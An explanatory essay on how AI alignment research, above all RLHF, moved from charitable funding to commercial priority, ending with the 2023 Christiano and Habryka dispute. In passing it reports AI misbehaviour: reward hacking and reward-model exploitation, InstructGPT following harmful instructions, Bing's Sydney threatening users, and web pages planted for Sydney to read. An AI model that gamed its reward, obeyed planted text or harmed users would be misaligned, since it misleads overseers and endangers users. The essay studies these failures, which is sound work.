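# Alignment research areas that moved from neglected public good to commercial priority

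## Why safety research is called a public good, and who paid for it from 2015 to 2017

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm through design mistakes or misuse. In the mid-2010s it was a small field that relied on charitable grants, university posts and voluntary support from a few company laboratories. A decade later, AI companies pay for several branches of it as an ordinary cost of selling a product, and venture investors have funded start-ups built around them.

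Four branches of alignment research stand out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score highly with a second model, which has learned human preferences. Red teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or situations in which an AI system behaves badly, so that developers can fix the faults. Jailbreak robustness is a model's ability to keep to its rules when users try to make it break them. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a neural network and how that produces its behaviour.

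A donor with a fixed budget for reducing the risks of AI wants to fund work that would not otherwise happen. In 2015, safety research clearly seemed to qualify, because economists had argued for half a century that firms spend too little on knowledge they cannot keep to themselves. Companies now willingly fund some of the same research. Either something changed after 2015, or the argument always applied less well to safety research than donors assumed.

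### Why firms underpay for knowledge

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who do not pay for it. A published training method is a public good. So is a lower chance of a serious AI accident, which also protects people who never bought the system.

The private return on research is the benefit its funder captures, minus the cost. The social return is the benefit to everyone, minus the same cost. The gap between the two depends on appropriability, the share of the benefit that the funder can capture.

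Richard Nelson, then at the RAND Corporation, made the case for basic science in a 1959 paper, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". Basic research is valuable because it makes later inventions possible, often many of them, but nobody can predict which. The firm that pays for it will probably not be the one that profits. A profit-seeking laboratory spends only until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, even though outsiders also gain from its research. Nelson inferred that if such laboratories do any basic research at all, that is a reason for society to spend more on it. Corporate funding therefore doesn't prove that a field has enough money.

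Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect underinvestment in research. Research is risky. Others can use its results without paying. And a finding can serve a million users as cheaply as one, so any price above the cost of passing it on keeps some people from using it. To illustrate the second reason, he described a metal that elaborate tests show to be heat-resistant. The discoverer might conceivably charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, but another inventor who reads the result and starts testing chemically related metals has also used the information, and no workable patent law would make him pay. Selling the knowledge privately is also difficult because a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. Arrow expected these problems to be worst for basic research,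 whose only use is as an input to more research. He concluded that government, or another body not governed by profit and loss, would have to pay, and he named private philanthropy among the possible backers of research institutes.

Nelson later qualified his part of this argument. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he wrote that he had been "partly captive" to the idea that basic researchers take little interest in applications. His own study of the transistor changed his mind. Much of what is called basic research starts from a puzzle about how some technology works, and he listed computer science among such fields. This matters for AI safety because research prompted by the faults of working machines is more likely to be valuable to the machines' owners.

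Companies also do a great deal of research. The forum post *R and D is a huge externality* puts American private spending on research and development at $463 billion a year, against $138 billion of public money, which is odd if leakage is as bad as Arrow thought. On the post's reading of the data, total spending is still well below what would be best for society. Firms can therefore underinvest in research while spending heavily on it, and a donor needs to know whether they would underfund a given project or not fund it at all.

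### The static funding rule

A small model makes the distinction exact. Let *B* be the total benefit of a project to everyone, *c* its cost, and *a* the share of *B* that a firm would capture if it paid. The private return is *aB* − *c* and the social return is *B* − *c*. A firm funds the work when

*aB* > *c*,

and a public-minded funder has a reason to step in when

*B* > *c* > *aB*,

that is, when the project is worth its cost to the world but would lose money for the firm.

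Suppose a research project costs $10 million (*c*) and produces $100 million in benefits (*B*). A firm that captures 5% of the benefits (*a*) would lose $5 million, so it turns the project down, although the world would have been $90 million better off. If the firm captures 40%, it makes $30 million after costs and goes ahead. The firm breaks even at *a* = *c*/*B*, here 10%, so a rise in the share it captures can change its decision even if the value of the research stays the same.

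At 5%, a donor's $10 million grant funds work that no firm would have done, but at 40% it may add nothing, because the company would have paid for the work and now keeps its money. This is crowding out, a fall in one funder's spending caused by another funder's spending on the same thing. But public funding can also support private work. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) stresses that open, exploratory research guides and complements what companies do in private. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a response to a critic of government science, points to drug development, which for-profit firms pay for but which relies heavily on publicly funded biology. A grant can therefore draw companies in. If it does, the area reaches commercial uptake, the point from which companies or investors fund it mainly because they expect to profit.

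The rule has three limitations that matter later. First, it treats a project as all or nothing, whereas firms also choose how much to spend. If each further dollar buys less than the one before, a firm that captures 40% of the benefit stops when the next dollar would bring the world $2.50, because its own share of that is one dollar. A firm that captures 5% stops at $20. So a company's arrival reduces the funding shortfall but doesn't eliminate it. Second, the rule leaves out risk. Arrow argued that a firm cannot insure itself against a failed invention, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed, and so it may refuse a gamble even where the expected *aB* exceeds *c*. A large corporation can partly insure itself by running many small projects. Third, the rule treats *a* as fixed, although a firm's share may rise from 5% this year to 40% in five years.

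Donors who reason this way look for neglectedness, meaning how few resources an area receives relative to what it could use well. Low spending alone does not show whether the neglect will last. An area may be underfunded because firms cannot capture its benefits, in which case it will probably stay underfunded, or because nobody has yet shown firms that the benefits exist, in which case a successful grant can end the neglect quite quickly.

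### How a firm can profit from a technique that anyone may copy

Open publication need not push *a* towards zero. *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), by the economist David Teece, argues that when imitation is easy, the profits from an innovation may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a seller needs to turn know-how into revenue, such as factories, distribution or after-sales service.

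His standard example is the CAT scanner, which he discusses at length in a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. The British firm EMI invented the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. It was far more sophisticated than the machines hospitals were used to, and they needed training and servicing that EMI could not supply. General Electric and Technicare, which already sold medical equipment, could supply both, and once the scanner was on the market they could take it apart and copy its essentials. EMI had lost its lead by 1978. In October 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. That same year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to turn to a rescuer.

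Teece calls an environment "tight" when a technology is easy to protect, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and "loose" when protection is almost impossible, as with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving some optimisation problems. A published machine-learning method is also almost impossible to protect. But a technique for making a language model follow instructions is worth little to a reader who has no language model. A firm with a large model, the data from running it and paying customers is in the position General Electric was in. It can profit from a published method whether or not its own staff wrote the paper.

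In Arrow's account, a firm raises its share of the benefit, *a*, by restricting use of a discovery through patents or secrecy, and that restriction reduces the total benefit to the world, *B*. But owning complementary assets raises a firm's *a* while leaving the knowledge free. A company can then publish safety research and still profit from it, so an outsider can learn very little from the publication about whether a donor was needed.

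The argument holds only if the complementary assets are scarce and specialised. Where competitors can easily rent or build them, everyone copies the method and customers get most of the gain. The argument also depends on timing. On Teece's account, complementary assets matter little until an industry has settled on a dominant design, and become critical afterwards. AI in 2016 had no settled product to which most safety techniques could attach, which would have kept *a* low for a while even for the companies best placed to gain.

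### The research list and the money

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems that safety researchers of the time wanted solved, and illustrated each with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (negative side effects). If rewarded for seeing no mess, it might shut its eyes (reward hacking). Its owner might not have time to check its work often enough to train it properly (scalable oversight). It might try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or apply habits learned in the office on a factory floor (distributional shift).

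Of the four branches that later became commercial, only RLHF has a clear precursor among the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The section on scalable oversight proposes training a model to predict a reward that the learner rarely sees, and it cites a study that used direct human feedback as the reward. Interpretability and attacks on AI systems each get one question in a list of related topics near the end. The interpretability question is "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?" The emphasis had shifted by 2022, when a list by Hendrycks and colleagues included resilience to adversaries and the monitoring of AI systems among the main unsolved problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents the two lists together.

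Some of the five problems were much more neglected than others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the original as a survey of about 170 papers. Amodei and colleagues reported a sizable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, and much less on side effects and reward hacking. They also presented the subject as commercially relevant. They wrote that reward hacking already forced engineers to do substantial extra work to make existing systems perform, and that a broken feedback loop in an advertising system meant a temporary loss of revenue. A speech recogniser that could detect its own uncertainty would have obvious practical value. Someone applying the static rule in 2016 could therefore have used the paper to justify, to some extent, setting *a* above zero.

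"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, whose salaries also came from mixed sources. Three worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and thanked it for encouraging them to publish. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Christiano also had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, under a programme that began in 2015. A company was therefore paying for part of this work before the largest safety grant of the period was made.

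That grant came in March 2017, when the foundation Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit, less than two years old, and most of its work went into advancing the state of the art in AI. It had first approached the foundation about funding for safety research, but the foundation instead proposed general support, with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joining OpenAI's board and overseeing its safety and governance work jointly with another director. The foundation expected the main benefits to come from this partnership and said that the case for the grant depended on it. It argued that working closely with a leading laboratory would do more good than backing any particular line of research, because nobody could plan well ten years ahead.

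This reasoning differs from the static rule, because the foundation was buying influence over an organisation it expected to matter and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had other sources of money. Counting the full $30 million as early spending on safety research would therefore overstate the total. The people involved also belonged to a small circle. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers by then, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

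The other notable grant of 2017 fits the rule much better. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI got, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the theory of very advanced AI and whose output no company had an evident use for. The foundation had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. It gave more in 2017 chiefly because a machine-learning researcher it rated highly wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, which concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance but now saw a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable, and it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

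None of this establishes that safety donors paid for the techniques that companies later adopted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites existing research on attacks against machine-learning systems and on training models to resist them, and red teaming was a military and computer-security practice long before it was used on chatbots. To show that RLHF, red teaming, jailbreak robustness and interpretability were funded mainly as safety work, one would have to check, for each, who employed the researchers and what their funders meant to support.

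## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from a 2015 proposal to a core product technique

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI systems on human judgements in 2015, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He thought the simplest plausible route to alignment was to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train the system towards the actions they rated highly. The main alternatives were to formally define human values or some notion of safe behaviour. Christiano's target was narrower. He later told Filan in an interview that he calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do.

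Christiano did not expect the simple version to be enough. People often cannot tell what an action will lead to, and a capable system might behave well under evaluation and then cause serious harm before anyone could react. He had ideas for dealing with these problems, but they all relied on training with human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this could never be practical, because algorithms needed far more feedback than people had time to give. They therefore took little interest in what might go wrong if it did work. Christiano wanted a basic method in place so that he and others could study the harder problems.

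An early proposal by Christiano already contains much of the eventual design. A question-answering system would learn from people's ratings of its answers. Because ratings are expensive, a second model would learn to predict them and would supply most of the training signal. Christiano also saw an advantage in collecting comparisons instead of scores. As a system improves, people can keep picking the better of two answers, but they would have to keep adjusting what a given score means.

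Documents from the period support his account of his motives. Kumar's *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (2016) describes the work behind Christiano's $50,000 Future of Life Institute grant, which drew on money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. In one example, a phone alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call. The situation is new to the phone, so it passes the decision to a human evaluator, whose verdict teaches it when to interrupt. Christiano proposed that other AI systems should help with the evaluation once machines understand the consequences better than the evaluator does. Slides by Christiano (2017) list expert feedback as one of three ways to train a weak system, the first step of a longer plan. In the second step, the expert and the trained system work together to find better decisions, and the later steps repeat the process. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*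 sets the same test for any such scheme: AI systems should become more helpful as they become more capable.

### An existing academic field

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high reward, and by 2017 academics had been using human judgements as the reward for years. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier papers and acknowledge that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two by Riad Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014. Akrour's group had worked on small problems, with rewards built from hand-coded features. Christiano and his co-authors said their main contribution was scale. They showed people short clips instead of whole runs, so they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human effort.

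Reinforcement learning from human feedback also drew on research that was commercial from the start. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trace their way of modelling preferences to research on ranking search results, some of which used people's clicks as feedback.

The funding was mixed too. Safety concerns motivated the project, but three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The other three worked at OpenAI. The paper thanked both organisations but did not mention the $50,000 grant. Open Philanthropy's general support for OpenAI helped to pay for RLHF only as part of everything OpenAI did. DeepMind (2017) announced the result as part of a continuing collaboration and pointed readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It also praised the system for two commercially useful qualities, that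 non-experts could teach it and that it needed little feedback.

### How the method works

RLHF starts from a model that can already produce passable output. For text, this is a language model trained to predict the next word, then usually trained further on examples written by people.

A labeller then compares two responses to the same input and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing responses than when scoring them.

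The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that reads an input and a response and returns a single number, *r*. Its training relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise contests. For two responses A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>).

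Only the difference between the scores matters. Chess ratings work in the same way, with the gap between two players predicting how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss on each comparison,

loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)),

which is small when the model gave the labeller's choice a high probability and large when it did not.

Suppose the reward model scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A with probability 0.69. If the labeller does choose A, the loss is 0.37. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected summary, so it is more than twice as large after a choice of B (0.69) as after a choice of A (0.31). After training on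 thousands of such comparisons, the model can score responses that no person has seen.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. Developers usually don't maximise *r* alone, because the reward model is reliable only for text like the text it learned from. They maximise

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)),

where *x* is the input, *y* the response, π the probability that the model in training gives to that response, and π₀ the probability that the starting model gave to it. The second term is a penalty for drift. It grows as the model comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely have produced, and β sets its weight.

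*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the ideal solution to this trade-off, which is to multiply each response's starting probability by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If A and B started out equally likely and A scored 0.8 higher, a β of 1 would make A 2.2 times as likely as B, and a β of 0.1 would make it almost 3,000 times as likely. With a small β, the result therefore depends heavily on the reward model being right about a modest difference in score.

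### From backflips to summaries

Christiano considered running the 2017 experiments with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that real people would make a stronger case. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then compared video clips one to two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on each choice. The learning system never saw the true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues needed about 700 comparisons to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The system improved substantially on most of them and matched or beat ordinary training on some, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, and an author gave the feedback on two of the robotics tasks,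 so comparisons between individual tasks are weak evidence.

The team also trained behaviours that had no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. In *Learning from human preferences*, Amodei, Christiano and Ray compared the result with a backflip trained on a reward function they had written by hand, and the second backflip looked much less elegant.

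The cost estimate in a footnote may have mattered more than any of the scores. Training on one Atari game took about $25 of computing and, at the American minimum wage, about $36 of labour. Human feedback now cost about as much as computing, which answered the objection about expense that had kept other researchers away. The experiments also gave an early warning of how the method could fail. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so it played endless rallies.

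Applying the method to language took longer. In mid-2017, Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford built a prototype with an older kind of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about that time and started a larger team to work on language models in 2018. Meanwhile, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with expert demonstrations on nine games. On seven of the games, the combined method beat imitation alone, but in some cases the agent exploited errors in the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made learned rewards the centre of a research agenda for getting AI agents to follow their users' intentions.

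Ziegler and colleagues published the language-model results in 2019. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and bought the labels from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They also added the drift penalty, taken from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and co-authors. Five thousand human choices were enough to train the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the trained model to the original at least 86% of the time.

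Summarising was harder. After 60,000 human choices, the models had mostly learned to copy. On news articles, 98% of the sentences in their summaries came word for word from the source. Labellers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit posts. Copying kept the summaries accurate and was quick to check for, so Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers had used it as a shortcut. The method had worked as designed, but it had reproduced a preference that the researchers did not share. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with Scale's labellers only 46% of the time.

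Stiennon and colleagues responded by managing the labellers more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and ongoing checks on agreement. They also collected feedback in large batches, because continuous collection had made quality hard to control. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, beat the human-written summary 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, did so 43% of the time. Length explained part of the advantage, since the preferred summaries tended to be longer, but the team's 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time after they corrected for length.

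The same experiments also tested the effect of relying too heavily on the reward model during training. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the predicted score kept rising while people's actual preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. The work had also become expensive. Training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for 320 days), and the labelling took thousands of hours. Because of this expense, the team didn't test what the same labour would have achieved if people had written more good summaries for the model to imitate. The results therefore show that training on feedback worked better than imitating the existing examples, but they don't show that collecting comparisons was the best use of the money.

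### InstructGPT and the private return

OpenAI was by then selling access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and customers had to phrase their requests carefully to get what they wanted. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it might respond to an instruction with more instructions. Members of Christiano's team began applying the summarisation method to GPT-3, and Ryan Lowe came to lead the effort.

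*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting family of models, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, wrote model answers and ranked outputs. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, using about 13,000 prompts. It then collected rankings on 33,000 prompts, with between four and nine responses to each. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so labellers produced a lot of data for each prompt they read. Many of the prompts were requests customers had typed into OpenAI's testing page.

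Labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers who had contributed no training data also preferred InstructGPT.

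These figures measure how well the models served a certain kind of customer, not whether a small model had become more capable than a large one. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 model of the same size. During training, labellers prioritised helpfulness over harmlessness when the two conflicted, and InstructGPT generally followed harmful instructions. When asked to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

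The method appealed to companies because it added little to the cost of training a model. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the original training of GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of calculation at a million billion operations per second. For the largest InstructGPT model, imitation training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. These figures leave out wages and failed experiments, but the team reported that even with those included, the total cost was a fraction of GPT-3's. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

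Under the static rule, a company that had already paid for the large model faced a small *c* and could see the benefit in its own customers' requests. OpenAI could also keep much of that benefit, because publishing the formulas did not give away its complementary assets: the model, a stream of real prompts and a trained team of labellers.

The training made GPT-3 worse at some standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax." They removed most of it by mixing some of the original text prediction into the reinforcement learning. This mattered strategically because they expected developers to avoid any safety technique that made a model less capable. Reducing this loss made RLHF easier to adopt as a safety measure and more attractive as a product improvement, and the two effects are hard to separate.

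### From one company's method to an industry

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers in January 2022. That date marks commercial uptake better than the release of ChatGPT in November, because OpenAI was already using RLHF to improve a product it sold. ChatGPT applied nearly the same training to conversation, and its popularity showed competitors how much demand there was. The amount of data also grew quickly. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2, a family of models it released in July 2023, up from the 5,500 used for an Atari game six years earlier.

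More data required more human labour, and companies looked for ways to replace some of that labour. Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, published a method called Constitutional AI in December 2022. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. In the first stage, a model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against a principle and rewrites them, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and judges which better satisfies a principle. The developers train the reward model on these judgements instead of human comparisons about harm, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. Anthropic still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness.

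With Constitutional AI, a model judges responses against written principles, so each extra comparison costs a little computing rather than a few minutes' wages. The standard is also easier to inspect because it is a written list rather than the habits of several thousand labellers. The risk is that the model being trained learns the judging model's mistakes. Constitutional AI resembles the second step of Christiano's plan, in which AI systems help people to evaluate, but it does not resolve how to check a judge that knows more than its overseers.

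Human labelling still grew. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the company that had supplied labels for the 2019 experiments. Press reports that summer put Scale's 2024 revenue at about $870 million and that of its rival Surge AI, which had grown without venture capital, at more than $1 billion. Both companies were private, so the revenue figures are less certain than the price of the deal. The revenue figures also cover more than preference data. Scale started out labelling images for self-driving cars, and both firms sell expert-written problems and worked answers. Even so, companies were paying far more for human judgement than any safety donor had.

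By then automatic checks had become a strong competitor to human preferences as a training signal. If a program can check an answer, as with a maths problem that has a known solution or code that must pass tests, the developer needs neither a labeller nor a reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on such checks to train the reasoning of R1, a model it released in January 2025, and other developers put much more of their effort into the approach. DeepSeek still used reward models based on preferences in R1's final stage of training, to make the model helpful and harmless on requests that no program could mark. Automatic checks took over tasks with clear right answers, and developers kept using human comparisons for matters such as tone, usefulness and judgement.

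Comparisons also became a way to rank finished products. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The rankings and the standard reward model both depend on the Bradley-Terry formula, so its accuracy matters commercially as well as scientifically. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports failures in Chatbot Arena of Luce's axiom, the formula's underlying assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The paper also tests the formula on more than 177,000 comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues released. Unlike the standard formula, the paper's model of the labellers allows some to be more consistent than others, lets the strength of a preference depend on how the two summaries are related, and includes a possible advantage for the summary shown first. OpenAI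 had paid for those comparisons six years earlier, and outside researchers could still use them for free to look for faults in a method that the whole industry had adopted.

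## The 2023 dispute over whether companies would have developed RLHF anyway

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published a defence of the RLHF work he had done between 2017 and 2020. Some people in AI safety thought the work had done harm through a capability externality, an increase in what AI systems can do that results from work meant to make them safer. They argued that RLHF had made language models easier to sell, and that the money that followed would bring dangerous systems sooner. Christiano's answer depended on what companies would have done without him, which a donor also needs to know before making a grant.

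He thought RLHF mattered little to revenue at that time. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and cruder methods could fix many obvious faults. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then companies would have ample reason to develop it themselves. He also thought safety researchers should expect their accidental contribution to capabilities to be small. There were few of them, they weren't trying to speed AI up, and they worked in a field where each extra person added less than the last. He acknowledged that the details of a particular case could overturn this.

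Christiano also stood by his original reason for wanting a basic method early, which was to make the harder problems easier to study. Researchers learn more about a method's failures by building it than by arguing about it. He also thought delay was harmful because it creates what he called an overhang. If models stay less useful than they could be, people underestimate them and invest little, and progress then jumps when they notice their mistake.

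In a footnote added much later, he made what he called a wild guess about the combined effect of his RLHF work and his part in early language-model training. He estimated that this work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

### From $10 billion to a few per cent

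Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports the AI safety community, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and said he had been arguing for two years that it would remove a commercial bottleneck. He said ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited RLHF with most of it.

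Christiano replied that ChatGPT had exposed a gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do, and that something else, probably the release of GPT-4, would soon have closed it. He therefore thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, than to count all of that investment as new. He also thought Habryka's method assigned too much credit for the investment. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) all had strong claims to credit, and the total of such claims would far exceed the actual variation in investment.

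Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that the success of particular products explained half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of the product-driven part to reach $10 billion, which Habryka found plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

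Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. On that definition, $10 billion was 2 to 5% of a year's total, and he said he would probably accept the figure. He also withdrew part of his complaint about credit. Some independent causes push investment up while others push it down, so their effects partly cancel. Their variances add, so if investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred such causes could each move it by $10 billion.

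They still disagreed about how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would arrive. Christiano thought a rise of 2 to 5% in a single year would bring it forward by less than a week, and the release of ChatGPT by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks for ChatGPT, partly because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment was. He also worried that having more large companies in the race would make regulation harder. In February, after analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

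All of these numbers are guesses, and the percentage depends heavily on what counts as AI investment. Another commenter expected the major companies to invest about $50 billion in total in 2023, and $10 billion would be a fifth of that. The estimates also cover ChatGPT as a whole, so estimating RLHF's effect requires deciding how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF caused.

### What the comparisons can isolate

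A clean test would require training one language model with and without RLHF, spending equal labour on each version, and releasing both to the public through the same website. Nobody ran that test, so each side relied on comparing products that also differed in other ways.

Christiano pointed to two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate written examples and model outputs that people had rated highly. For text-davinci-003, it added reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. This pair comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, although OpenAI warned that its models might also differ in their training data. The two models provide much less evidence about the value of human feedback, because text-davinci-002 had already learned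 from human ratings.

Comparisons on ordinary requests may also miss what a company cares about. One commenter suspected that reinforcement learning did more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. Another pointed out that average performance on tame test questions is weak evidence of how well a model resists users who try to make it misbehave. If a company decides whether to release a chatbot based on its worst answers, a training method that only modestly improves the average answer could still be very valuable.

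Christiano gave more credit to the way OpenAI had presented ChatGPT, as a conversational assistant that anyone could use. OpenAI had already been selling models that followed instructions, and they had caused far less excitement, so a capable model was clearly not enough. But ChatGPT was also free and trained for conversation. OpenAI had released 003 only a few days before ChatGPT, so the earlier lack of excitement was mostly about 002, which was not as good as ChatGPT. One user who had tested 002 in conversation found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out, though he admitted that he might have prompted 002 badly.

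Then in February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF. On that basis, Habryka took Sydney as an example of what the next-best method produced, and thought it was not commercially viable. Christiano agreed that Microsoft had trained it poorly, but he thought careful imitation training would have done much better. Sydney repeated itself in ways that 002 and an early version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, though neither had used RLHF. Sydney could also read web pages, so users could plant text for it to find. The episode is evidence that a badly behaved chatbot embarrasses its owner, but it doesn't show that Sydney behaved badly because it lacked RLHF.

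In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, sides with Habryka. He treats it as settled that Sydney had no RLHF, and he also cites the InstructGPT result, in which labellers preferred a small model to one more than a hundred times its size. Ngo mistakenly describes the larger model as already trained by imitation, which would have made the result strong evidence against Christiano. The larger model was GPT-3 without any such training, while the small one had been through both imitation and reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that the two stages together helped a great deal, but not how much each contributed.

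Ngo also reports an objection from the AI researcher Beth Barnes that InstructGPT had probably learned the preferences of the particular labellers who trained it. He later conceded that correcting for this might greatly reduce the apparent hundredfold advantage. Labellers outside the training group also preferred InstructGPT's outputs, which weakens the objection, although OpenAI had found them through the same suppliers.

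Christiano claimed that good written dialogues would have made ChatGPT about as successful. This depends on how collecting preferences compares with writing more examples, a comparison that OpenAI's summarisation team had left out in 2020.

### Who else would have built it

Habryka also recalled an argument that he attributed to Christiano from earlier conversations. It held that if a lack of RLHF were holding back sales, researchers who wanted more capable AI would already be working on it. They were not, so it probably wasn't a commercial bottleneck. Habryka said he might have the details wrong. Christiano's reply restated his view that others would have developed RLHF eventually, but it neither confirmed nor disowned this argument.

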